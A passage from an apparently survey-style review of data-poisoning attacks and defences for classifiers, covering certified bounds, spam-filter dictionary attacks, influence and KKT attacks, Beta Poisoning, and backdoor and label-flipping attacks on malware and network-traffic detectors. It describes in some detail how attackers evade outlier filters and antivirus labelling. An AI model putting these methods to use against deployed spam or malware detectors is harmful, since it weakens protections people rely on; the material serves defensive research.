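To find a low ceiling, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly looked for the worst permitted point for the current model, then adjusted the model to fit that point better. The collected points also form an attack, which gives a lower bound to compare with the ceiling. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, most of the attack points were packed tightly around a single point at the edge of the permitted region, although the method allowed the attacker to spread them out.

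Steinhardt and colleagues first analyzed an "oracle" defender that, unrealistically, knew the true class means and combined the class-mean and slab filters. With 30% poison, the upper bound on test error was 7% for the digits and 10% for a set of dog and fish photographs. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4% on either dataset.

The same defender did much worse on text. On 25,000 film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean set raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the verdict. Steinhardt and colleagues think these features enlarged the permitted region without moving the classes further apart. The Enron emails were also much easier to attack than the digit images, and the ceiling on damage for the emails was well above what the attack achieved. Malware data with thousands of features may behave more like the text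 than the digit images, but these results don't establish that.

### When the poison moves the means

A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that may include the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the means this way, 30% poison raised the test error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the photographs. At 5% poison or less, they could still certify that both datasets were resilient.

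The damage comes mostly through the slab filter, which measures distance along the line between the estimated means. Enough poison can rotate that line. In an example with 1,000 benign files with mean $(0,0)$ and 1,000 malicious files with mean $(4,0)$, the attacker places poison labelled benign at $(4,5.2)$. The poison has the same first coordinate as the malicious mean, so a filter using the true means would give it a slab distance of 4.

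With 60 poisoned files, 3% of the clean set, the benign mean shifts to about $(0.2,0.3)$ and the slab distance is still 3.4. With 600, or 30%, the mean shifts to $(1.5,1.95)$. The line between the class means now slopes, and the poison's offset from the benign mean is almost perpendicular to it, so the slab distance falls to about 0.03. The distance used by the class-mean filter is still 4.1, down from 6.6, but in a space with thousands of features the filter's threshold would probably be too loose to catch the poison.

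How far the line rotates depends on the amount of poison and its average position, so the same amount of scattered poison with the same average would rotate it just as far. The best attack may still need only a few locations. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that four distinct points, two in each class, suffice in a relaxed version of the problem. In each class, one point has a positive loss and pulls on the boundary, while the other has zero loss and only shifts the class mean.

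A defender could estimate the means from a small set of trusted files instead. Koh and colleagues warn that such defences are particularly vulnerable if an attacker compromises the trusted set, for instance with a clean-label file that a human reviewer accepts. They also point to later methods that estimate a mean under much milder assumptions about the data.

Computing the ceiling requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. It does not cover models with non-convex losses, which include most neural networks. Koh and colleagues leave open whether the framework can include the loss filter. Because the ceiling applies to average loss, it offers little protection against targeted and backdoor attacks, which can leave the average almost unchanged.

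### Curvature around a cluster

A defender can look for traces of poison in the trained model instead of the training data. A strong backdoor should make the model unusually sensitive to input changes in the direction of the trigger. Granziol measures this sensitivity as curvature, using the input Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most strongly. A defender would check whether one of these directions stands out from the rest.

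His law for kernel ridge regression relates this curvature to the success of the attack. In the previous section's notation, a tight cluster at distance $r$ from a test file changes the file's score by $\Delta f$. With the bell-shaped kernel, which he calls exponential, the slope of that change is $r/\ell^2$ times $\Delta f$, where $\ell$ is the length scale. The visible curvature is the square of the slope:

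$$\Lambda=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2$$

Suppose $\ell=1$, $\Delta f=0.5$, and clean data alone produce a background curvature of 0.05. At $r=1$ the curvature is 0.25, five times the background. At $r=0.1$ it is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the background, although the score changes by the same amount. The curvature falls because a bell curve is flat at its peak. A near-clone, Granziol's term for a test file almost on top of the cluster, gets nearly the full change in score but hardly any slope.

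Adding more poison would not make such an attack detectable. For $\Lambda$ to reach 0.05 at $r=0.1$, the score would have to change by more than 2.2, but in this model the change levels off just below 1 however many copies the attacker adds. At $r=1$ the cluster does become detectable, but with $c=100$ that takes 59 copies, because the curvature starts out very small and grows with the square of the score change. An attacker could not hide a cluster this way in a linear model. Its slope is the same everywhere, so a large change in score comes with a noticeable change in slope.

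Like the formula for the score change, the law assumes a tight cluster and a negligible influence from other data, here on the slope as well as the score. It also leaves something out. For squared loss, the full input Hessian is

$$\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+(f-y)\,\nabla^2 f$$

and $\Lambda$ measures only the part before the plus sign. The rest vanishes if the model fits the label exactly, but not otherwise. In the near-clone example, suppose the file's score was zero before the poisoning and the loss uses the poison's label, $+1$. The omitted part then adds about 0.25 in every direction, a hundred times more than $\Lambda$. Curvature that is equal in all directions doesn't point to the trigger, but it would raise the overall level. Granziol's claim that such attacks are "provably" invisible to spectral tests is therefore too strong as it stands.

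His experiments used images, mainly from CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, and deep neural networks instead of kernel regression. As the law predicts, an attack with a small L-shaped trigger began to work at lower poisoning rates than were needed for the leading eigenvector to resemble the trigger. The trigger sometimes showed up in a later eigenvector instead, so a defender who checked only the leading one could miss it.

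The result was less worrying for a different trigger, which warped each image slightly. The warping was hard to see, but it left a grid pattern in the leading eigenvector at a poison fraction of only 0.1%. Granziol could compare the eigenvectors with triggers he had planted himself, but a defender would have to recognise an unknown pattern, which is easier in a picture than in a list of file properties.

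### Penalising steep gradients

Granziol's proposed remedy acts during training. It adds a penalty for loss that changes steeply with the input:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert^2$$

A larger $\kappa$ makes the trained model smoother. For the bell-shaped kernel, the penalty has the same effect as a longer length scale. Clean files further away then also influence the model's predictions around a pile in an otherwise empty region, so the pile alone no longer determines them.

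Granziol's near-clone condition is that $r$ be small compared with $\ell$, so a longer length scale makes it easier to meet, not harder as he argues. If $\ell$ rises from 1 to 2 while $r=1$ and $\Delta f=0.5$, the curvature falls from 0.25 to about 0.016. The background would probably fall too, but the penalty seems more likely to weaken the poison than to expose it.

Increasing $\kappa$ worsens the fit to all the data, including clean files. Granziol proves for kernel ridge regression that the training error always rises with $\kappa$, while the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit, always fall. A smooth model can't easily distinguish a small poisoned exception from a small genuine one, such as a rare malware family that resembles ordinary software.

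The image experiments show roughly how large the tradeoff is. In the runs below, Granziol put the trigger and a false label on about 2% of the images outside the target class. He also randomly cropped and flipped the training images, a standard practice that made the penalty more effective.

| Passes through the data | $\kappa$ | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% |
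| 90 | 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| 90 | 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 450 | 10,000 | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 450 | 30,000 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 450 | 100,000 | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 passes, raising $\kappa$ from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the attack success rate to 7% but lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points. Training for 450 passes at $\kappa=100{,}000$ recovered about four of those points but raised the attack success rate to 71%. Both measures were then almost the same as after 90 passes at $\kappa=30{,}000$. Granziol sees some improvement in the trade-off from longer training, and the table does show a small one. At an attack success rate of 82%, accuracy is 82.3% after 450 passes and 80.9% after 90. His conclusion that the combined method produces networks "immune to data poisoning" is much stronger than these results support.

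### Other ways to look

Another test may easily detect a cluster that this curvature test misses. The law depends on how the model responds at one test file and does not account for how the poisoned points are arranged in the training data. Thirty copies of one point pass the neighbour filter because they are so close together, but a defender who searched for unusually close groups would find them.

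*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on this idea. It applies density-based clustering, which groups closely packed points, to a few chosen features. The method doesn't need input gradients, so it also suits ensembles of decision trees, which are common in security and whose scores change in jumps. Density alone doesn't prove poisoning, because successive versions of an ordinary program can also form a tight cluster. A defender who deleted every dense group would lose many legitimate files.

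## Experiments on spam filters and other linear classifiers

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes nearly useless by adding about 100 emails to a training set of 10,000. Each added email contained tens of thousands of words, and the team did not try to get them past an outlier filter. Ten years later, Koh and colleagues built attacks that could pass five such filters, and much of the attacks' success came from clustering the poisoned data.

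### Dictionary emails in SpamBayes

SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0, typical of legitimate mail, and 1, typical of spam. If a word appears in a share $s$ of the spam and a share $h$ of the legitimate mail, its raw score is $s/(s+h)$. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a message, and classifies the message as legitimate, spam or unsure.

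In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain as many words as possible, and the filter trains on them as spam, which raises the spam score of every word they contain. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a word appears in 0.2% of the spam and 1% of the legitimate mail. Its raw score is 0.17. After 101 dictionary emails, it appears in 111 of 5,101 spam emails, or 2.2%, and its score is 0.69. A more common word, found in 4% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate mail, also starts at 0.17 but rises only to 0.23. Rare words are easy to flip because few clean training emails contain them, just as a local classifier is easiest to flip where it has few clean neighbours.

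Nelson and colleagues tested two word lists for poisoning a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. One was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The other held the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts, and it worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. After 101 attack emails built from the Usenet list were added, making up 1% of the combined set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

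Each attack repeated one word list under an empty header, so its emails were all the same point in feature space, the tightest cluster possible. They were also conspicuous, since at 2% of the combined set, the Usenet emails contained more than six times as many words as all the original training mail. Nelson and colleagues tried a simple screening test that trained small filters with and without each email and rejected any email that did too much harm. In a preliminary experiment, it caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

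The same test failed against a second attack, aimed at a single future email such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words in that email and sends spam containing them. The harm shows up only when the target arrives, so a test on existing mail misses it. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 12 of the 20 targets (60%). Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 emails as 16% of the original inbox, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.

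### Following the gradient

Koh and colleagues, in work first circulated in 2018 and published in 2021, took on the harder task of raising the test error of a linear support vector machine with poisoned points that an outlier filter would keep. The positions of these points affect the test error through the trained weights, so a direct search has to retrain the model for every position it tries. Their three attacks avoid most of this computation in different ways.

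The influence attack improves the poison in small steps. It computes how the test loss $L$ would change if a poisoned point $\tilde x$ with label $\tilde y$ moved slightly:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde x}=-\,g^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

The factor on the right measures how the move changes the point's pull on the weights. Multiplying by $-H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts that change into the change in the weights after retraining. The vector $g$, the gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights, then converts this into a change in test loss.

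The attacker moves the point in the direction that raises the test loss, brings it back to the nearest permitted position if it has left the permitted region, retrains and repeats. Since two locations are enough for a linear classifier, only two points need to move, one per class. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this kind of gradient search in 2012, without the filters, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. The search can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even if a much better position exists elsewhere.

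### Choosing the bad weights first

In the KKT attack, the attacker first chooses the weights that the defender's model should end up with, which Koh and colleagues call decoy parameters, and then looks for poisoned data that produces them. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the minimum of a loss.

Good decoy weights misclassify many test emails but still fit the clean training data fairly well, since otherwise a small amount of poison could not make them the best choice. To find such weights, the attacker flips the labels of selected test emails, adds several copies of them to the clean data and trains on the mixture. The attacker uses this mixture only for planning and never sends it to the defender. For Enron, varying which emails were selected and how many copies were added gave 99 sets of weights, and the team kept 48 after dropping those that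 were clearly worse than another set.

For each set of decoy weights, the attacker then tries to satisfy

$$g_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\theta_{\text{decoy}}-\epsilon_+x_++\epsilon_-x_-=0$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the average gradient of the clean data's loss at the decoy weights. The poison is placed at $x_+$ with the label spam and at $x_-$ with the label legitimate. The amounts at these two locations, as fractions of the clean set, are $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ respectively.

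Suppose the first two terms add up to $(0.06,-0.03)$ and the attacker labels all the poison as spam. If the poison is 3% of the size of the clean set, the equation gives $x_+=(2,-1)$. At 1%, it gives $(6,-3)$, which is three times as far out, where a filter is much more likely to discard it. When no permitted position solves the equation exactly, the attacker chooses the one that comes closest.

This search is fast because, once the decoy weights and the split between the two labels are fixed, the attacker only has to solve a convex problem, without retraining the model. The attacker solves it for seven different splits and keeps whichever poison gives the highest test error. The defender's model doesn't have to learn the decoy weights exactly for the attack to work. Aiming for very harmful weights and missing them sometimes worked better than reaching less harmful ones.

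Decoy weights also help the attacker evade the loss filter, which scores points with a model the attacker can't know until the poison has been added. If the attack works, that model should be close to the decoy, so the attacker can require every poisoned point to have a low loss under the decoy weights.

### High loss now, low loss later

The min-max attack builds on Steinhardt and colleagues' method, which repeatedly adds the permitted point that the current model fits worst. When the attacker adds little poison, that method can choose points that no good model would fit. These points then have little effect on training, and the loss filter discards them.

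Koh and colleagues added a limit of 0.25 on each point's loss under the decoy weights. For example, suppose the current model gives a point labelled legitimate a score of 1.5, so its loss is 2.5. If the decoy weights would give it a score of −0.9, its loss under them is 0.1, which is below the limit, so the attacker can use it. The point strongly affects the current model, but its effect fades once the model has moved close to the decoy. Without this limit, the loss filter held the error on Enron to 10.0%.

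Word counts must be whole numbers, which causes a further difficulty for all three attacks. The attacker can round a count of 0.3 up to 1 with a probability of 30% and down to 0 otherwise, which keeps the average the same but tends to move the email farther from the class mean. A hundred words with counts of 0.3 add 9 to a point's squared length before rounding and 30 on average afterwards. A point that was well inside the class-mean filter's threshold can therefore end up outside it. To account for this, Koh and colleagues limited the expected squared distance after rounding. They also used each rounded email two or three times, to stop the rounding from scattering the cluster.

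### Results against the filters

The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean set, or 124 emails for Enron, which has 4,137 training emails. The defender fitted a filter to the combined data, discarded the most unusual 5% of each class and trained on the rest. For Enron, this removed about 213 emails, more than the attacker had added. Koh and colleagues tested each of the five filters separately against the same poison and judged an attack by the filter that limited it most.

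| Attack | Enron error, test data known | Enron error, test data unknown | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 4.8 hours |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

The clean model misclassified 2.9% of the 1,035 test emails, or about 30. The min-max attack raised that number to about 245. On the IMDB dataset of 25,000 film reviews, the same proportion of poison raised the error from 12% to 29%. The influence attack was too slow to run on the reviews.

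These error rates count mistakes of any kind. An attacker who only wants to get one spam campaign through needs far fewer errors and would avoid causing more, because people soon notice a spam filter that is wrong about a quarter of all mail. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether the filters can remove coordinated poison than about what a spammer would choose to do.

### How much the clustering contributed

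To find out what clustering added, Koh and colleagues removed parts of the influence attack on Enron in two steps. Removing the improved rounding lowered the error by a few percentage points. When they also let the poisoned points move separately, the loss and subspace filters discarded many of them, and the error under those filters never exceeded 11%. The scattered points still stayed within the limits of the class-mean and slab filters.

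Most of the drop came with the second step, which is good evidence that concentration helps poison survive filtering. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the scattered version had to optimise about 124 positions instead of two, starting from randomly chosen emails with flipped labels, and some of its points may have ended up in worse places. It also covers only one attack on one dataset.

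A cluster most obviously defeats the neighbour filter, but Koh and colleagues single out the loss and subspace filters as the ones that caught the scattered poison. Replacing the neighbour filter with one that is harder to evade would therefore not have solved the problem.

Updating the filter's limits as the poison shifted them added only a few percentage points of error on Enron. It mattered more on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, where adding 30% poison increased error by 7.5 percentage points with updating and 1.1 without it.

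### What the attacker has to know

The highest figures assume the worst-case attacker, who knows even the test emails. Koh and colleagues also tested some weaker attackers on Enron.

Hiding the test emails reduced the damage but did not prevent it, as the table shows. The attacker used the clean training emails instead. The influence attack weakened the most, probably because it had fitted its poison closely to the test emails available to it. For an indiscriminate attack, the errors of 16.5% and 19.0% are more realistic, since nobody knows exactly which emails will arrive next.

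A mistake about the defender's model hurt the attacker more. When the defender trained with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, or used logistic regression instead of a support vector machine, all three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter removed much of the damage. That filter scores each email with the model the defender actually trains, so poison tailored to a slightly different model can stand out. Koh and colleagues think attackers could compensate by staying further below the filter's threshold, but they would then have fewer positions to choose from for the poison.

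Koh and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time. An attacker who lacked the test data and also guessed the wrong model would presumably do worse than in either experiment. In every case the attacker had the clean training set. They expect that a similar dataset would do nearly as well if the training set is large, but they did not test this. Their reason is that the attacks use the clean data mainly through its average gradient.

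Koh and colleagues also tried an attack that could only choose real test emails and flip their labels. With 3% poison and only the class-mean filter, it raised the error by about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 to 20 for attacks that could also choose the words. Composing messages is easy when the model only counts words, because a list of words in any order will produce the required counts, but getting spam labelled as legitimate is harder.

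SpamBayes and the Enron classifier also leave out much of what a complete filter does. Nelson and colleagues noted that SpamAssassin, another open-source filter, used its learned classifier as only one part of its strategy. Corrupting that part would not necessarily change the final classification as much.

### Datasets that resisted

The same amount of poison did far less damage to some image classifiers. The table compares the influence attack on three datasets.

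| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Clean error | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23% |
| Dog and fish photographs | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |

Koh and colleagues report 23% for Enron in this comparison and 18.3% in their main one, so the exact value is uncertain, but the order of the datasets is clear.

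Koh and colleagues suspect that text is easier to attack because it has more features and because a straight boundary separates its classes less well. The ratio of features to examples can't be the whole explanation. It is about 1.2 for Enron and 1.1 for the photographs, yet the error rose by 20 percentage points on Enron and 7 on the photographs. Class separation seems to matter as well, which fits the later theorem of Suya and colleagues. The results on digits also suggest this. The attack barely affected the easy task of separating 1s from 7s, but when Koh and colleagues ran the min-max attack on all ten digits, the error rose from 7.5% to 13.7% under the loss filter and 15.2% under the class-mean filter.

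A company can't safely assume that the 24% figure or the reassuring result for the digits applies to its own detector. It would have to run the attacks on its own data.

The advice on regularisation, the penalty on large weights, is also unsettled. On Enron, error under the class-mean filter generally rose with the strength of the penalty, although a defender might expect a stronger penalty to limit the influence of a few bad emails. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily penalised model can't fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse. A stronger penalty did sometimes help the loss filter find the poison.

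### Beta Poisoning

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker needs this kind of optimisation. Their attack, Beta Poisoning, never trains the defender's model. It places points where one class is most common and labels them as another. A straight boundary can no longer separate the two classes, so the trained classifier misclassifies some of the training points.

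The attacker needs a sample of data similar to the defender's and picks a target class. The attack estimates how common the target class is around a possible poisoned point $\tilde x$:

$$p(\tilde x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\tilde x-x_i\|^2}{h}\right)$$

The $x_i$ are the $N$ examples of that class in the attacker's sample, and $h$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. To make the search easier, the attack builds $\tilde x$ as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples and adjusts only the weights $\beta$ until the density stops rising. About 15 examples were enough for images of digits, so the search adjusted about 15 weights instead of 784 pixels. The attack repeats the search with a new random selection of examples for each additional poisoned point.

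The best position for a single poisoned point is usually away from the centre of the opposite class. In the midpoint classifier from the theory section, with 1,000 benign files around 0 and 1,000 malicious files around 4, placing 250 files labelled benign at 4 moves the boundary from 2 to 2.4, while placing them at 6 moves it to 2.6. Beta Poisoning has a weaker effect per point but requires a much simpler calculation.

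Cinà and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that distinguished frogs from ships in the CIFAR-10 images. They added 75 poisoned images to 300 clean ones, making 20% of the combined set poisoned. Their attack took 9 seconds, while an earlier gradient-based attack took about 4.7 hours. The gap was smaller against a support vector machine on handwritten digits, at about 11 seconds compared with two minutes. Their attack did comparable damage to the slower ones, and sometimes more when the defender used little regularisation.

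In the Beta Poisoning experiments, weaker regularisation made the models more vulnerable, the reverse of the Enron result. Koh and colleagues had noticed the same conflict with an earlier study and suggested that it arose because that study did not filter its training data and had few training examples for its number of features. The Beta Poisoning experiments did not filter their training data either. The shortage of training examples is a less convincing explanation, because the Enron data also have more features than training examples.

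Beta Poisoning produces clustered points as a side effect. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Gulciftci and Gursoy found that many of the attack's points lie very close to one another, near the mean of the target class. They attribute this to how the attack combines typical examples and then moves towards the densest region, and they built defences that search for such groups.

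Cinà and colleagues used no outlier filter, so their results can't be compared directly with the filtered Enron results. At a low poisoning rate, a slab filter would probably flag points that carry one class's label but sit at the other class's mean. It is less clear whether it would do so at the rates they used. If a class has 200 clean images and the attacker adds 100 at the other class's mean, the estimated class mean moves a third of the way towards the added points, which makes them look less unusual. Few attackers could supply a fifth of a large company's training data, though a small organisation that trains on its own mail might be easier to poison at that rate.

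The attack depends on the classifier being linear, because a more flexible model can keep the damage close to the cluster. Gulciftci and Gursoy report that Kara and colleagues tested Beta Poisoning on linear and non-linear models and showed that it was effective on the linear ones. Koh and colleagues leave open whether their own attacks would work on neural networks, where poison that works with one random initialization might fail with another.

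### Searching for the worst possible attack

None of these attacks has been proven to be the most damaging one possible. The influence attack can get stuck, the KKT attack depends on a good choice of decoy weights, and Beta Poisoning doesn't use the model. The errors they caused are therefore lower bounds on the error the best attack could cause under the same conditions.

In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) tried to close this gap. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points with labels chosen in advance and sets their features, all scaled between 0 and 1, to maximise the trained model's loss on the clean data. A global optimisation program reports the most damaging attack it has found and an upper bound on the loss any attack can cause. If the attack's loss equals that bound, it is provably the worst possible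 attack.

The difficulty is that the poison's positions and the trained weights are both unknown, and the condition linking them contains the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. Costa and colleagues replace that curve by using an inequality. Write a point's loss as $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^t)$, where $t$ is larger the worse the model fits the point. For any number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\phi(t)+\phi^*(\alpha)-\alpha t\ge 0,\qquad \phi^*(\alpha)=\alpha\log\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$$

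and the left side is zero only when $\alpha$ equals the slope of the loss at $t$, which is the point's weight in the training condition. Forcing the left side to zero for every point therefore forces the model to be properly trained. Costa and colleagues combine these requirements into a single convex inequality, which leaves products of two unknowns as the only awkward terms. They also calculate limits on those unknowns, which the program needs to rule out large parts of the search.

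On eight datasets, the new version gave much tighter upper bounds than a direct formulation within the same time limit. Attacks found by ordinary local search worsened predictions on most of the datasets, but proving that an attack was the worst possible remained difficult. Costa and colleagues also could not simplify the problem by assuming just two poisoned locations, because the two-location theorem allows fractional copies of points, whereas their attacker must add a whole number of points with each label. Their defender uses no outlier filter, so the attacker can place points where the filters in the Enron experiments would have ruled them out.

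## Experiments on malware and network-traffic classifiers

An attacker can poison a word-counting spam filter with gibberish, but poisoning a malware classifier is more constrained. Malware that carries the planted pattern must still run, and the harmless files that add the pattern to the training data must usually still pass antivirus scans.

Attackers also cannot freely choose every feature's value. When Severi and colleagues attacked malware detectors in 2020, their tool could change only 17 of EMBER's 2,351 features in arbitrary Windows programs. Most of the others were counts that a hash function had spread over a fixed number of slots, so it was very hard to give them chosen values. Some of the rest depend on one another. For instance, adding a writable section to a program also raises its total number of sections. Network-traffic features are also linked, because protocols use particular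 ports and one training point summarizes many connections.

Because attackers rarely set the labels, the main experiments up to 2023 used clean-label poison. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 instead caused antivirus products to supply wrong labels.

### Trigger attacks from 2020 to 2023

In 2020 Severi and colleagues tested clean-label triggers on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. They planted a pattern in benign training files, then added the same pattern to malware. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues used a trigger to hide one chosen piece of malware while the detector still caught the rest of its family. In 2023 Severi and colleagues extended their work to botnet traffic.

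| Study | Classifier | Poison, share of training set | Attack success rate | Effect on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, Windows programs | Boosted trees | 1% | Over 97% | Accuracy down by less than 0.1 points |
| Severi and colleagues, Windows programs | Neural network | 1% | 95% | Accuracy mostly close to the original 99.1% |
| Severi and colleagues, Android apps | Linear support vector machine | 2% | 57% | Accuracy down by at most 0.03 points |
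| Shapira and colleagues, Windows programs | Boosted trees | 8.7% | 100% | Accuracy down from 97.9% to 97.1% |
| Shapira and colleagues, Windows programs | Neural network | 7.5% | 100% | Accuracy down from 95.7% to 94.9% |
| Severi and colleagues, botnet traffic | Boosted trees | 0.1% | Up to 70% | F1 score changed by less than 0.037 on average |

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The 1% rate for Windows programs is 6,000 poisoned files to 600,000 clean ones.

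To choose a trigger, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that splits a model's score for one file into a contribution from each feature:

$$\text{score}(x)=\phi_0+\sum_j \phi_j(x)$$

Here $\phi_0$ is a baseline, and $\phi_j(x)$ is the contribution of feature $j$, positive if it points to malware and negative if it points to benign software. Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how much influence it has and in which direction.

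The experiments compared two ways of setting the trigger's feature values. The first gives each influential feature a value that is rare or only weakly associated with either class. After three or four features, no clean file has the same combination, so the poisoned files occupy a region of feature space with no clean files in it. The second uses a combination that already occurs in benign software, so hundreds or thousands of clean files may share it. With both methods, the poisoned files cluster only in the trigger features, which numbered 8 out of 2,351 in the strongest attack on boosted trees.

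The neural network was harder to attack, and the size of the trigger mattered more than the amount of poisoned data. The 95% attack success rate in the table is for a trigger of 32 features. With 128 features, the rate rose to 99%.

Those high rates assume that the attacker can give any feature any value found in benign files. With only the 17 editable features and 1% poison, triggers of the first kind got 41% to 44% of malware past the boosted trees, and a trigger that blended in with benign software got 17% past. Severi and colleagues had expected the blended trigger to be less effective, because ordinary files that share its values weaken the poison's effect. Doubling the poison to 2% largely offset the restriction on features.

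They also checked whether the altered files still worked by running 100 benign and 100 malicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. Where the tool inserted the trigger, the benign programs always kept their benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still did its malicious work. With the files that the tool could not alter counted as failures, an attacker could use up to 75% of the benign programs and 47% of the malware. That is probably enough for an attack, since the attacker can choose which files to use. Two commercial antivirus products also left the benign labels unchanged. This supports the clean-label assumption, although public labels draw on dozens of products.

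Shapira and colleagues needed far more poison. Their trigger was a set of three harmless structural additions to each file, which affect only a narrow part of the feature space. They added it to the benign files closest to the target malware. The poison was therefore compact in the features that describe those additions and loosely gathered around the target. Randomly chosen benign files also worked, but less well.

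Shapira and colleagues repeated the test on 23,400 malware files from 234 families. A poison rate of about 4% cut the detection rate to 50%, and the rates in the table cut it to zero. The paper's abstract describes a fall from 99.23% to 0%, but in the experiments 99.23% is the success rate of a test that detects a different attack. The starting detection rate is therefore unclear, though the fall to zero is well supported. The attack requires many poisoned files. On EMBER, a rate of 8.7% is about 52,000 files, and they estimate that a fully successful attack on a real training pipeline would take a few million.

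They argue that the precision is worth the trade-off. For comparison, they ran an attack that targeted whole malware families and could change features without restriction. With 1% poison, it lowered boosted trees' detection of a targeted family from 95% to 47%, but it also lowered accuracy on the whole test set from 98% to 95%, which a company would be more likely to notice.

The traffic experiments needed the least poison. Severi and colleagues built triggers from the eight most important features of each training point, such as counts of connections and sums of bytes. An attacker can only add connections, so the researchers chose values that could be produced by adding traffic. Each poisoned point is ordinary traffic with a short run of added connections, so the poisoned points resemble one another in those eight features but otherwise reflect whatever the machine was doing at the time.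 With 1% poison, the attack success rate reached 95%.

The attacker also needed less access than expected. Severi and colleagues ranked the features either with SHAP, which requires many queries to the victim's model, or with simple decision trees trained on the attacker's own small sample of traffic. On average, SHAP worked no better than the decision trees. Picking eight features at random gave erratic results.

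The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious traffic that the detector catches. On clean traffic, boosted trees scored 0.959 before poisoning, so a drop of 0.037 would leave 0.922, which a careful operator might notice. Plain accuracy would hide the drop because nearly all the traffic is benign, which is also why both models had an accuracy of 0.999 before poisoning.

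### Mislabelled variants around a target

Yang and colleagues' 2026 attack, Bi-Iocane, drops both the trigger and the correct labels. It exploits a difference between antivirus products and learned detectors. Antivirus products still rely heavily on specific byte patterns, so a small change can reverse their verdict. Learned detectors mostly use properties of the whole file, which such a change barely affects. For example, changing 50 bytes in a 500,000-byte file can't change any byte value's share of the file by more than 0.01 percentage points.

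The altered file therefore has a new label but almost the same position in feature space. Lightly modified copies of it carry the same wrong label and form a tight cluster around the original. As in the local-majority example, this cluster can outvote the few clean files in the neighbourhood. At test time the attacker uses the original file, unchanged and without a trigger.

The attack can be used for evasion or defamation. In evasion, the attacker gives malware a benign label so that the trained detector lets the original malware through. In defamation, the attacker gives harmless software a malicious label so that the detector blocks it.

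Yang and colleagues first measured how easily they could flip the labels given by 13 antivirus engines running on their own machines. Changing fewer than one byte in 10,000 on average turned a malicious verdict into a benign one in 91% of attempts. The rate was lowest for Microsoft Defender, at 83%. Turning a benign verdict into a malicious one worked on 10 of the engines, with an average success rate of 86% on those 10.

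They then trained eight detectors. One used EMBER-style features, two used raw bytes, and the others used file structure, machine instructions, program graphs or images made from the file's bytes. The full dataset had about 241,000 Windows files, of which 70% were for training. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 benign files from the test set, all of which the clean detectors had classified correctly.

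For the main test, a file counted as benign only if all 13 engines passed it. The table compares this rule with labels from Microsoft Defender alone. The poisoning rates are shares of the combined set, and the success rates are averages over the eight detectors.

| Poisoned files per target | Rate per target | Rate for all 60 targets | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
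| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

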